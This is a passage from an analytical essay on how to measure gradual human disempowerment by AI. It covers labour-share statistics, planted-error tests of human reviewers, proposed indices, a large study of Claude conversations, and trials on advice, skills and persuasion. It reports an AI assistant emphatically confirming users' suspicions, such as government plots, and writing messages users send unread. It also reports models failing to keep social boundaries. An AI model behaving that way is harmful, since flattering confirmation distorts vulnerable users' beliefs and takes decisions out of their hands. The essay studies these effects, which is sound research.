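2. Estimate how much self-employed people earn for their work, by multiplying the hours they work by the average hourly compensation of employees.
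3. Add the two amounts together and divide by the value of what the sector produces.

The result covers businesses outside farming, about 75% of the economy. It excludes government, so it would not show AI replacing civil servants.

The estimate for the self-employed is the weakest part. As Mullin (2019) explains in *Three Measures of Labor's Share*, a typical business owner puts in both time and money, so their income is part wage and part return on investment. The bureau assumes that an owner's hour is worth the same as an employee's, which has produced impossible results, such as 17 quarters between 1981 and 1987 when the estimated labor income of the self-employed exceeded their total income.

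Other statisticians make different choices, and their figures differ widely even for the same quarter. The table below gives four American labour shares for the second quarter of 2026. One is the official headline figure, from the bureau's *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The other three come from DiSalvo and York's analysis of the national accounts in *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, published by the Tax Foundation, a think tank.

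| What counts as labour income | Divided by | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' pay and benefits | Gross domestic income | 50.4% |
| Employees' pay and benefits, plus an estimate for the self-employed | Output of businesses outside farming | 52.8% |
| Employees' pay and benefits | Net income | 68.3% |
| Employees' pay and benefits, plus everything the self-employed earn | Net income | 77.4% |

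Gross domestic income is all the income the economy generates, and in theory it equals GDP. Out of every dollar, employees received 50.4 cents, owners received nearly 17 cents in after-tax profits, interest and rent, and the self-employed received 6.7 cents. Nearly 17 cents covered depreciation, the cost of replacing worn-out buildings, equipment and software. Most of the rest went to taxes such as sales taxes, tariffs and corporate income tax. DiSalvo and York argue that nobody receives depreciation or these taxes as income, so they subtract both to get net income.

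The bureau suggests using net output to study how workers share in what is available to consume, and gross output to study whether pay keeps up with productivity. Neither question is quite about human influence, but gross output is probably the closer measure, because machines that need constant replacement still use resources that people could otherwise use.

These differences explain most of the gap between two figures readers are likely to see. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share at around 60% of American GDP. In December 2026, International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* that pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and that 2026 was on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The 60% comes from the Penn World Table, an academic database that counts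 some self-employed income as labour income, while the 49.6% counts only employees, so labour didn't lose ten points in the two years between the sources. Adding all self-employed income to the second-quarter figure would raise it from 50.4% to 57.1%.

Kulveit and colleagues also describe the labour share as remarkably stable for over a century, a claim that is harder to defend. On the Bureau of Labor Statistics' headline measure, it fell from 65.8% in early 1947 to 62.8% at the end of 2000 and 56.0% by the end of 2011. It recovered to 58.4% in 2016 before falling to its latest low. DiSalvo and York reply that, as a share of net income, employees' pay is now 68.3%, close to its late-1940s level of about 69%, though below the 75% of the 1970s. They are right that whether the share is at a record low depends on the measure. But in their own figures, the share that clearly goes to capital has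 risen from 13% to 22.6% since the late 1940s, with more than half of that rise since 2000.

### What moves the labour share

AI can't explain most of the fall in the headline labour share since 2000, because about two thirds of it had happened by the end of 2011, long before companies had generative AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reviews several other explanations. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, who studied more than 50 countries, attributed about half of the decline to cheaper investment goods, especially computers, which led firms to use more capital and less labour. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin pointed to firms importing labour-intensive parts. They also traced about a third of the American decline to the assumption about self-employed people's hourly earnings. The labour share also moves with the business cycle. It fell by an average of 1.3 percentage points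 within three quarters after the six recessions before 2016.

Cheaper computers count against AI as the cause of the past decline, but the hypothesis of gradual disempowerment predicts the same process on a larger scale, with machines becoming cheap enough to replace workers.

The labour share can also fall when people have lost no influence. Suppose an economy generates $100 of income, of which workers get $50, and a new tariff raises prices enough to bring in $2 of revenue. If nothing else changes, workers still get $50, but out of $102, so their share falls to 49%. Workers' bargaining power also doesn't depend on their share of income. The engineers who keep a power grid running, for example, earn a tiny fraction of the output that would stop if they went on strike.

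The labour share can also hold steady while most people lose their influence. If a firm replaces 100 clerks on $60,000 with AI and ten managers on $600,000, its wage bill is $6 million before and after. The clerks have lost their income and any leverage over the firm, but the labour share hasn't moved. The Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that the measure can't account for inequality between workers. The labour share would also stay the same if all 100 clerks kept their jobs and salaries but spent their days approving whatever AI recommended.

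A fall of one or two percentage points in the labour share is almost no evidence of disempowerment. If the share fell to 30% on every definition and stayed there through a boom, accounting choices could not explain the fall, and it would be strong evidence that the economy depended much less on human labour. But by then workers might find it hard to recover much of the bargaining power they had lost, so the labour share is more useful for confirming disempowerment than for warning of it.

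### AI's share of GDP and AI spending

Kulveit and colleagues want statisticians to measure AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital. The national accounts currently have no category for AI, so they divide a data centre's earnings among its owners' profits, its engineers' pay and the depreciation of its chips. When a lawyer drafts a contract with AI, statisticians would have to decide how much of the fee to credit to each. They already face a similar problem in dividing self-employed people's income between labour and capital, but this one would be much larger.

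Even a perfect measure of AI's share of GDP could mislead, because GDP values work at its price. If lawyers used to charge $1,000 for a contract and competition pushes the price of an AI-drafted one down to $10, AI could draft every contract in the country and still contribute very little to GDP. AI's share of GDP would be most informative where AI is expensive, or where its use grows faster than its price falls.

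Unsupervised spending is a closer measure of influence because it concerns who decides where money goes. But supervision is hard to define. A manager who gives an AI purchasing agent a monthly budget and reads its report may have more control than one who clicks "approve" on thousands of separate orders. Trading algorithms and logistics software were making purchases without individual approval well before current AI systems, so the total would start high. Companies keep records of such payments, but there seems to be no public total.

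Counting the major decisions that AI makes has the same problem, because a person usually signs them. The best evidence on how companies divide work between people and AI comes from interviews. Armstrong and Shah (2026), in *Humans in the Loop*, describe what a working group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found in more than 20 companies in healthcare and life sciences, retail, finance and manufacturing. Where these companies used generative AI, professional and technical staff increasingly oversaw processes they had previously carried out themselves. Some customer service representatives, for example, now monitor a bot's conversations with customers.

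The companies used AI to clear near-routine tasks that held up more valuable work, and to help novices perform as if they had more experience. They also used it to predict what in-house experts would say, based on the experts' past writing. This last use is the most relevant to measuring influence, because the expert keeps her job and salary, and the firm may even follow her views more often, but colleagues no longer have to ask her. They therefore don't find out if she has changed her mind or would have objected to a particular project.

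Armstrong and Shah found no consistent effect on the skills that jobs require. They note that supervising machines can mean running a nuclear plant, which is well paid and absorbing, or minding factory equipment, which often isn't. They also found that employers, and often employees, had a lot of discretion over how to use AI, which is some evidence against the idea that competition leaves firms no choice. But these were large employers in the early stages of adoption, and competition may limit their discretion more later. Armstrong and Shah studied how AI could support better jobs and didn't measure how often the new supervisors changed what the AI did, which an index of human influence would need to include.

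### Culture and law

For culture, it makes sense to count only widely consumed content, because a billion AI-written pages that nobody reads matter less than one hit song. But the human-made share of this content doesn't measure who or what selects it. If people wrote every song but a recommendation algorithm determined which ones anybody heard, the share would still be 100%. The share can also understate human influence. If a director uses AI to make a film she could never have afforded otherwise, it might count as a loss for human culture.

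Bestseller lists, music charts and view counts show what people consume but not how it was made, and creators who use AI may have reasons to hide it. Researchers could now audit a few hundred of the most popular works each year, using interviews to find out who decided what. This would be more informative than software that estimates whether a text came from AI.

Kulveit and colleagues also suggest tracking how common and deep relationships between people and AI become, and testing how well AI systems can write persuasive prose, affect people emotionally or invent ideologies. They point out that most AI benchmarks focus on technical tasks that are easy to score. Tests of persuasion could warn of AI's possible effects on culture before they happen, but they wouldn't measure its actual influence, which also depends on whether people listen to it.

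For the state, the complexity of legislation is a proxy for whether people can understand the law. It has the best data of all the new indicators, because laws are public and anyone can count their words, exceptions and cross-references going back decades. But tax codes were incomprehensible long before AI, so complexity alone doesn't show that AI has reduced human influence. AI that explains the law could also make a complex code easier for ordinary people to use. And a law that required an agency to follow its AI system's recommendations would count as simple if it were one sentence long, even though it would reduce human influence.

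AI's role in policymaking and security matters more and is much harder to observe. Procurement records can show that a ministry bought an AI system, but not how often officials overrule it, and a politician who asks a chatbot what to think about a bill leaves no public trace. Police and military use matters most, because soldiers and officers who can refuse orders are one of the last checks on a government. It is also the use that governments are most likely to keep secret.

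Checking whether policy changes when voters change their minds comes closest to measuring influence itself. Political scientists already compare opinion polls with what governments later do. But elections are infrequent, so a real decline in influence could take many years to show up in the data. This method also can't distinguish voters who persuade their government from voters who were persuaded to want what the government was going to do anyway.

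Kulveit and colleagues also propose measuring how power passes between the economy, culture and the state, for example by tracking the use of AI in lobbying and financial regulation. Where lobbyists already have to register, governments could require them to disclose their use of AI.

### Testing whether people are still in charge

Most of these indicators track how much people use AI, so they can't distinguish AI that augments people from AI that displaces them. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* proposes also collecting evidence about what happens when people use AI.

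One possible measure of human influence is how well people can predict what a system will do. Researchers could ask a loan officer to guess the AI's decision on each of 50 applications before seeing it, and repeat the test each year. If her guesses get worse, she probably understands the system less well than she used to. But some systems, such as chess programs, are useful because their users can't predict them.

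Asking people is cheaper. *Protect Decisions that are Yours to Make*, by AHA Labs, cites figures showing that more than 56% of workers use AI at work but only 22% feel confident judging the quality of its output. This low confidence is worrying, although people who feel confident can also be wrong. Interviews, which the MIT study used, give a fuller picture but are slow and hard to compare across countries or years.

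The most promising proposal is to plant errors that a human reviewer ought to flag, then check whether the reviewer flags them. Airports already do something similar by inserting images of weapons into baggage screeners' X-rays.

Suppose two welfare offices, North and South, each decide 10,000 claims a month. In both, AI drafts every decision and a person approves or rejects it. Testers add 100 faulty drafts to each office's queue.

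| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that AI drafts | 100% | 100% |
| Decisions that a person reviews | 100% | 100% |
| Planted errors that reviewers catch | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Real errors in a month, if 5% of drafts are wrong | 500 | 500 |
| Real errors that get through | 50 | 450 |

People in North have a real say over who gets benefits, while people in South mostly sign what the AI writes. The offices would still look identical under any measure of AI adoption or any rule requiring human oversight. In the last row, we assume that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones.

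South's reviewers may behave as they do without being lazy. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) covers a position paper in which Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that people pay less attention when an AI agent keeps asking for approval, and that long periods of automation may erode the skills they need to supervise it. If they are right, North could become like South without any change in its rules or staff.

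Testers have to count false alarms, because reviewers who reject 90% of all drafts at random will also catch about 90% of the planted errors. Testers also need a baseline from before AI. If South's reviewers used to catch only 10% of the mistakes that human clerks made, AI hasn't reduced their vigilance.

Detecting a small decline takes many planted errors. A hundred are plenty to tell a catch rate of 90% from one of 10%, but to have a good chance of noticing a decline from 90% to 85%, testers would need about 700 in each round. That is more than the 500 real errors the office sees in a month, so reviewers would spend much of their time catching planted ones. Testers could spread the errors over a year, which would delay the warning, or pool many similar offices, which would reveal less about any one of them.

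A commenter on the forum post adds that planted errors mostly reveal failures that testers expect, and don't account for the reasons an institution might not act on a warning. Managers may worry about legal liability or respond too slowly. If North's managers act on only one flag in five, the office corrects 18 of the 100 planted errors, which is hardly better than South could do. A complete test would follow each error until somebody fixes it.

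Catching errors is also only one part of influence. North's reviewers enforce rules that somebody else wrote. If AI wrote those rules, a perfect score would show that people apply them faithfully, but not whether people could change them. Planted errors therefore work best as a test in courts, hospitals, banks and government offices, where right answers are fairly clear, and worst in parliaments and boardrooms, where people argue about what the right answer is.

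### Indices and dashboards

Several groups have tried to bring such measures together. One project, a Gradual Disempowerment Index, is meant to define and track how much agency people are losing. It appeared in a list of emerging projects that accompanied Wiblin's interview with David Duvenaud for 80,000 Hours, recorded in August 2025. But in 2026, AHA Labs wrote that science had no reliable way to measure gradual disempowerment.

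The website *Tracking AI Influence* is a dashboard with key indicators of AI's influence on economic, cultural and social systems and a feed of recent news. It doesn't describe any test of whether its indicators track human influence. AI's influence isn't quite the same as lost human influence, because AI could gain influence over a hospital's decisions while patients also gained some, at the managers' expense.

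AHA Labs, a small project that Nowe Moore leads, plans to build a new measure from experiments. It divides disempowerment into a loss of oversight (people can't follow how decisions are made), a loss of agency (they can't decide without AI) and a loss of impact (their decisions change nothing). The plan is as follows:

1. Hold a focus group with professionals to sort decisions into types, such as filtering, ranking and recommending.
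2. Test AI models on each type under conditions known to impair judgment, such as time pressure or ambiguous information. Record how often the models make mistakes and how often they encourage people to give up control.
3. Ask volunteers to share their AI conversations and fill in a short daily questionnaire, to estimate how often people rely on AI too much in each situation.
4. Combine how serious the failures are with how often they happen, to get an expected risk for each type of decision.

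The project depends heavily on the assumption that a ranking task goes wrong in much the same way in hiring as in medicine, which may be false. If the assumption holds, researchers wouldn't need a new study for every profession. The project's schedule puts preliminary studies and a prototype in 2026 and wider use from 2027 onwards, so the project is still a research plan. It also measures risk in individual decisions, and adding up those risks wouldn't show whether an economy or a state still depends on people.

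*The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues) proposes a composite measure of how power is distributed among the groups that shape AI or are affected by it. The measure is useful for seeing whether a few companies are gaining power relative to everyone else. But because it tracks how power is divided among these groups, a society could score well even while all of them were losing influence to AI systems.

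None of these projects has yet produced a validated index of human influence. To validate one, researchers would need to check it against cases where the answer is reasonably clear. At a minimum, the index should be higher for citizens of a working democracy than for subjects of a dictatorship, and it should fall when a government abolishes elections. It would be harder, but more valuable, to test whether a fall in the index predicts that a government or an employer will treat people worse a few years later.

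### How weights decide the verdict

Anyone who combines indicators into one number also has to decide how much each counts. Suppose researchers score human influence out of 100, and over five years the scores change like this:

| | Economy | Culture | State | Equal weights | State counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 80 | 50 | 50 | 60 | 57.5 |
| Fifth year | 60 | 50 | 65 | 58.3 | 60 |

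With equal weights, the index shows a loss of human influence, but if the state counts for half and the economy and culture for a quarter each, the same data show a gain. The result changes from a loss to a gain once the state's weight is more than a third larger than the economy's. There is no neutral way to choose the weights. Researchers can also shift them unintentionally. If they include both labour share and AI's share of GDP, they count much the same change twice, because the two are likely to move together.

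Averaging also assumes that strength in one system makes up for weakness in another. A society with scores of 90, 90 and 0 has the same average as one with 60 in everything. But if people have no influence over a state with an automated army, their influence over the economy may not last long. Multiplying the three scores and taking the cube root gives 0 for the first society and 60 for the second. This better fits the argument by Kulveit and colleagues that misalignment in one system spreads to the others. A good index would include every component score and show which weights would reverse its conclusion.

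### Goodhart's law and who should keep the index

An index that people take seriously will change how they behave. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being reliable once people treat it as a target. A government that wanted to raise the labour share could give business owners a tax break for taking their profits as salary. A studio could credit a person as the author of AI-generated work to which they had contributed almost nothing. If welfare offices lost funding for missing planted errors, they would soon train their staff to spot planted errors in particular.

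Kulveit and colleagues argue that the more profit firms give up by complying with limits on AI, the more reason they will have to evade them. Firms will have the same incentive to manipulate the measures that trigger such limits. Douglas thinks red tape to prevent gradual disempowerment is "basically doomed in the long term, and pretty crucial in the short term", and that it depends on finding barriers that are useful and feasible. Researchers can slow the decay of the measures by changing the planted errors often and by keeping some measures out of any system of rewards, so that they can compare the targeted figures with ones that nobody has a reason to manipulate.

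Governments are well placed to maintain an index of human influence because they can compel companies to hand over data and already run statistical offices. But a government that no longer depends on its citizens may benefit from their loss of influence, and an official figure showing that loss would help its opponents. Such a government could undermine the index without falsifying data by exempting the security services, counting any decision a person signs as a human decision, or ending the survey's funding.

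AI companies hold much of the relevant data and have an incentive to present AI use as empowering. Universities and charities have less to gain from doing so, but they can't compel anyone to share records. The most practical arrangement is probably for a government to collect and publish the component data, and for several independent groups to build competing indices from it. This already happens with labour share. DiSalvo and York could challenge the official headline figure only because the government publishes national accounts detailed enough for outsiders to calculate it differently.

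## What evidence from individual AI users can and cannot show

AI companies hold records of millions of conversations in which people ask what to believe, what is right and what to do, so evidence about individual users is much easier to collect than evidence about an economy or a state. The largest study so far, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. Two of its four authors, Douglas and Duvenaud, also co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment", and the other two worked at Anthropic.

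### Situational disempowerment

Situational disempowerment has three parts: inaccurate beliefs, value judgments that depart from a person's own values, and actions that depart from those values. Sharma and colleagues illustrate them with a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a local forest. An AI might convince her that the site is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there. She might instead know the facts but come under pressure, without noticing, to put economic needs ahead of the forest. Or she might know the facts and want to protect the forest, but ask an AI to draft a public comment because she is short of time. If the comment misstates her position, her action no longer fits her values.

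By design, the definition depends on whether people understand their situation and act on their own values, not on how much power they have, so it applies to prisoners and millionaires in the same way. Losing a skill counts only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or to act on their values, so a sailor who switches from navigating by the stars to GPS has lost nothing in this sense.

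Transcripts rarely reveal what somebody's values are, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A doctor has this kind of potential over a patient, because the doctor controls both the treatment and much of what the patient knows about it, even if the doctor never misuses that position. The study looked for three kinds:

- Reality distortion potential: the AI could distort what the user believes, for example by confirming that the government is plotting against them.
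- Value judgment distortion potential: the user leaves moral judgments to the AI, such as whether a partner is "toxic".
- Action distortion potential: the user hands over decisions or actions that involve their values, for example by sending a break-up message exactly as the AI wrote it.

It also recorded four amplifying factors, which aren't disempowering in themselves but might make disempowerment more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it for daily life, and vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis.

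### How the study rated conversations

The researchers used Clio, an Anthropic tool for studying conversations without reading them:

1. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, screened conversations from one week in December 2025 and discarded those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. About 110,000 remained.
2. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, rated each of these from "none" to "severe" for every kind of potential and every amplifying factor.
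3. Opus also described the behaviour it found. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group for the researchers to read.

To check Opus's ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations that users had shared as feedback, giving 350 ratings. Opus's ratings matched the person's exactly in 74% of cases and came within one level in 96%. The 96% figure is less impressive because random guesses on a four-level scale would come within one level 62.5% of the time if all levels were equally common.

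Fifty conversations are also too few to validate the rates of rare events. The study found roughly 1,140 conversations with severe reality distortion potential. If Opus had wrongly given that rating to one in 150 of the conversations that passed the screening, nearly two thirds of those 1,140 would be errors. The screening could also have made the rates too low, because the screening model discarded about 12% of the conversations it should have kept. The rates are best read as rough orders of magnitude, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating them as precise.

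### What it found

Anthropic published approximate rates for each level in a post about the study:

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion potential | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| User vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |

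Severe cases are rare, but at the same rates, an assistant that had 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. The rate of moderate or severe potential varied widely by topic. It was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle according to the paper (9.5% in Anthropic's chart), 5% to 6% for health and for society and culture, about 1% for business and finance, and close to zero for software development, the most common topic.

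Users usually asked for the kind of response they got. In the typical case of reality distortion potential, a user presented a suspicion, Claude emphatically confirmed it, and the user built on it. Claude rarely invented anything. In cases of action distortion, users often asked what to say to a partner or relative and accepted a complete script.

The study found signs of actual distortion in far fewer conversations, 0.048% for beliefs and 0.018% for actions. Some users sent a message Claude had written, then came back and said "it wasn't me". These figures probably leave out many cases, since most people who regret a message have no reason to tell the AI.

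Users can also give a conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher proportion of thumbs-up than average, for all three kinds of disempowerment. Approval fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their values or adopted judgments that weren't theirs, but not when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. This suggests that approval is a poor warning signal, especially for false beliefs. The ratings don't show that people prefer disempowering answers, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

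Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which companies use in training to score answers by how good people would find them. They generated 360 conversations designed to tempt an assistant into disempowering answers, collected 32 answers to each, and selected the highest-scoring answer from increasingly large samples. The share of selected answers that were disempowering stayed roughly the same as the samples grew, so the preference model did not strongly favor or penalize such answers.

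The study's examples show how hard it is to distinguish disempowering replies from helpful ones. In one, an overwhelmed user who has a report due and hasn't eaten asks the AI to decide what to do. The preference model favoured a reply that told the user to eat and then work for 45 minutes over one that gave nearly the same advice but left the decision to the user. The study classed the favoured reply as disempowering, though many people would call it helpful.

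### Why the trend is hard to interpret

Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. This comes from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, because Anthropic doesn't keep ordinary conversations long enough to track this change. The rise also appeared within high-risk topics, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain it.

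A change in who gives feedback could raise the share of rated conversations that have disempowerment potential. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 rated conversations have it and 400 are complaints about broken code. If better models make those complaints disappear, the rate rises from 5% to 8.3% without anyone becoming more dependent on AI. People may also have grown more comfortable telling Claude about their problems, which could raise the rate.

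The models may have changed too. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on six behaviours that they think support human agency, using 500 simulated user queries for each behaviour. Average scores ranged from 24% for asking clarifying questions to 42% for respecting a user's unusual values. Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% on keeping social boundaries, for example by declining to be a user's boyfriend, but Claude 4 models scored 12% to 24%. Anthropic released the first Claude 4 models shortly before the sharp rise in June. However, the rise took place over months, and Claude 4 models were among the best at encouraging learning. The benchmark also scores single replies to simulated users, so it can't show what happens to real ones.

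The main weakness of the Claude study is that it has no comparison with life without AI. Without AI, someone who believes his neighbours are spying on him might have found an online forum that agreed, and someone writing a break-up message might have asked a friend for help. The study also examined conversations one at a time, so it missed harm that builds up over months and cases where users later reconsidered. It didn't count the conversations that left people better informed or more able to act on their values.

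### What randomised trials add

Randomised trials provide the missing comparison, at least for short periods. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 people in the UK. Most talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the advice group said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. The advice group followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice, but ended up no happier than the control group.

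That is strong evidence that people act on what AI tells them, though it relies on their own reports. It doesn't show that they lost control, since following good advice can be sensible. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with poor reasons. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), a trial with 3,793 adults, found that AI advice can, depending on its design, reduce well-known biases such as the sunk cost fallacy.

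The evidence on skills is more worrying. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some participants an AI assistant for a set of fraction problems, then took it away without warning. On the last three problems, the AI group solved 57% and the control group 74%. This comparison was probably unfair, because the researchers excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, and weak participants in the AI group could avoid exclusion by asking the AI. A second experiment tested participants beforehand and kept 585 of them. The gap was smaller, with the AI group solving 71% and the control group 77%. Participants who mostly asked the AI for answers did worst, at 65%, while those who asked for hints solved 76%. But participants chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them may explain part of that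 gap.

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews trials that found both gains and losses in skill. In one, with about 1,000 high school students, a GPT-4 tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores by 17% on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints raised practice scores even more, with no detectable loss on the exam. In another trial, with 211 people, access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. AI seems to build or erode skills depending on how much of the thinking people still do.

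The skills that matter most for human influence are those people need to check AI's work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz about the library and were not significantly faster. InfoQ's *Anthropic Study* (2026) reports that the trial had 52 participants, and that those who asked the AI conceptual questions scored at least 65%, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%.

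Evidence that experienced professionals lose existing skills is weaker. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study of 19 doctors who began using AI in colonoscopies. In procedures without AI, they found precancerous growths 28.4% of the time before they began using it and 22.4% of the time afterward. But the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and the doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI.

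*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested persuasion by having 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six AI models, three quarters of them about policy proposals and the rest about travel. After about ten minutes, views on American political questions had moved by an average of 0.94 points in either direction on a scale from 0 to 10. Average opinion tended to shift the same way as in deliberative polls, in which ordinary citizens study an issue, question experts and discuss it in small groups. This is mildly reassuring, although AI could move opinion in the same direction for worse reasons.

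The trial also tested whether AI makes people think alike. The spread of opinions grew by about 0.1 points, whereas it had shrunk by 0.13 in the deliberative polls. The growth didn't differ significantly from the control group's, so a single conversation seems to have little effect on the diversity of opinion. AI may still make people's writing more alike, since Sharma and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people who used AI produced more similar work. These trials all tested brief use of models that companies have since replaced, and none followed people for years.

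### From individuals to society

Sharma and colleagues argue that the disempowerment of individual users could contribute to gradual disempowerment. Before people compete with autonomous AI, they will compete with teams of people and AI. Suppose the people in these teams are often situationally disempowered, so that the teams' work expresses different values from the work of people alone. If the teams still win because they are faster or more capable, more and more of the work that shapes the economy and culture will depart from human values.

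This could happen, but the argument depends on several premises that the study doesn't establish. One is that distortion is common in the work where teams compete. The data suggest otherwise, because rates were much higher in private matters than in business, and lowest in software development. Anthropic later let outside researchers study roughly 250,000 conversations from spring 2026, and a Stanford group found that people delegated consequential tasks in over half of them. But people set the direction in nearly three quarters, and usually adapted what Claude produced.

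The argument also assumes that the distortions add up. If AI persuades one resident to support clearing the forest and another to oppose it, both are disempowered, but the town's decision may not change. The argument also compares teams with people working alone, although the teams' toughest rivals may be other teams whose members use AI and stay in charge. Competition favours disempowerment only if staying in charge puts a team at a greater disadvantage than the mistakes it prevents would. Finally, customers, editors and voters would have to accept the results, because they either don't notice the change or can't do anything about it.

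Even if all these premises were true, individual and collective influence could move in opposite directions. Suppose 101 residents vote on a series of local questions, and each question has an answer that would serve them all best. On their own, each resident picks that answer 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is then right about 98% of the time, because the mistakes mostly cancel out. If everyone instead follows the same AI, which is right 70% of the time, each resident votes better than before. But they all make the same mistakes, so the majority is also right only 70% of the time. Whoever controls the AI's answers can also decide any vote.

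If the residents used different AIs that made independent mistakes, the town would do better than it did without AI. But using models from different companies might not make the mistakes independent, since Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall differences in how six such models changed people's views.

Individuals can also lose control while their group's views become better represented. Suppose 70 of 100 residents want to keep a forest and the other 30 want to clear it, but only ten have time to write to the council, and six of those want to clear it. Then AI drafts a comment for every resident, and they all send it unread. Each resident has given up control over their own words, and one draft in ten on each side argues for the opposite of what the resident wants. But the council now receives 66 comments for keeping the forest and 34 for clearing it, which is much closer to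 what the town wants.

Chat records also contain almost nothing about bargaining power, which workers can lose even while AI makes them more capable. Sharma and colleagues accept that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much situational disempowerment, so low rates in their study are weak evidence against it.

Closing the gap would take a trial that randomises whole groups and measures effects on both individuals and groups. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) offers a small model for this. The study recruited 711 people for 80 online sessions and, in the main experiment, randomly assigned each session to no AI help or one of two kinds of AI help. The discussions lasted only 12 minutes. A trial about influence would need to follow real groups, such as tenants' associations or union branches, for a year or more.

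Few groups would now agree to give up AI, so the trial could vary the kind they use. Some groups would get one shared assistant that gives answers, and others would get a mixture of assistants that give hints. Researchers would record what members want before they consult the AI, then check whether the group's decisions follow those wishes and change when the wishes change. They would also test members' skills without AI and, with members' consent, link the results to usage records, as Fan proposes for learning. Because each group makes only one set of decisions, the number of groups matters more than the number of people. Detecting a medium-sized effect (half a standard deviation) would take about 130 groups.

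Testing the argument about competition would also require a market. Researchers could have three kinds of teams bid for the same paid design or writing jobs: people working alone, people with an AI that makes decisions for them, and people with an AI that leaves decisions to them. Before the bidding, team members and customers would state what they value in the work. If the teams that let AI decide won most of the jobs, and their work moved away from what both members and customers had said they valued, that would be the first direct evidence for the argument.

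## Which feedback loops dominate and whether losses can be reversed

A loss of human influence in one place doesn't have to spread. Clerks whose firm replaces them with AI may find other work, vote for a government that taxes the firm, or persuade its customers to leave. Gradual disempowerment threatens people as a whole only if losses tend to cause further losses. This requires reinforcing feedback loops, which amplify a change, to be stronger than the balancing loops that counteract it.

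Kulveit and colleagues expect the reinforcing loops to dominate. They argue that the ties between the economy, culture and the state carry harmful influence as easily as helpful influence. For example, regulators restrain companies, but companies also lobby regulators, and the tobacco industry used its money for decades to shape government policy and public attitudes to smoking. The paper argues for these loops but doesn't measure them. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, draws part of the argument as a flowchart, from capable AI through lost jobs to people who can't afford to live, but doesn't quantify it either.

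### Four reinforcing loops

The table grades the evidence for each link in the main loops. "Measured" means someone has estimated the effect for AI. "Plausible" means there are precedents or clear incentives but no such estimate. "Conjectured" means the link is supported only by argument.

| Loop | Link | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Profits and policy | Automation moves income from workers to owners | Plausible |
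| | Owners use the money to influence policy | Plausible |
| | The new policy speeds up automation | Plausible |
| Skills | People expect automation and train less | Plausible |
| | People who practise less lose skills | Measured for a few skills, over short periods |
| | Less skilled people hand more work to AI | Plausible |
| Redistribution | People without wages depend on the state | Plausible |
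| | A state that doesn't need its citizens serves them less | Plausible |
| | Citizens lose still more of their economic position | Conjectured |
| Culture | AI changes what people believe and want | Measured for single conversations |
| | People vote and shop in ways that give AI a larger role | Conjectured |
| | AI's larger role increases its effect on culture | Plausible |

In the first loop, owners spend part of their growing income on lobbying, campaign donations and media. Governments then keep the taxes and rules that make people more expensive to employ than machines, and automation speeds up. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI companies already have reason to oppose some regulation. Companies that invest heavily in frontier AI also own most of the largest social media sites, so they can reach voters as well as politicians. The tobacco case is good evidence that money can buy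 policy for a long time, but it doesn't show how much more policy additional spending would buy. Businesses also lobby against each other, and those that sell to ordinary people lose customers if wages collapse.

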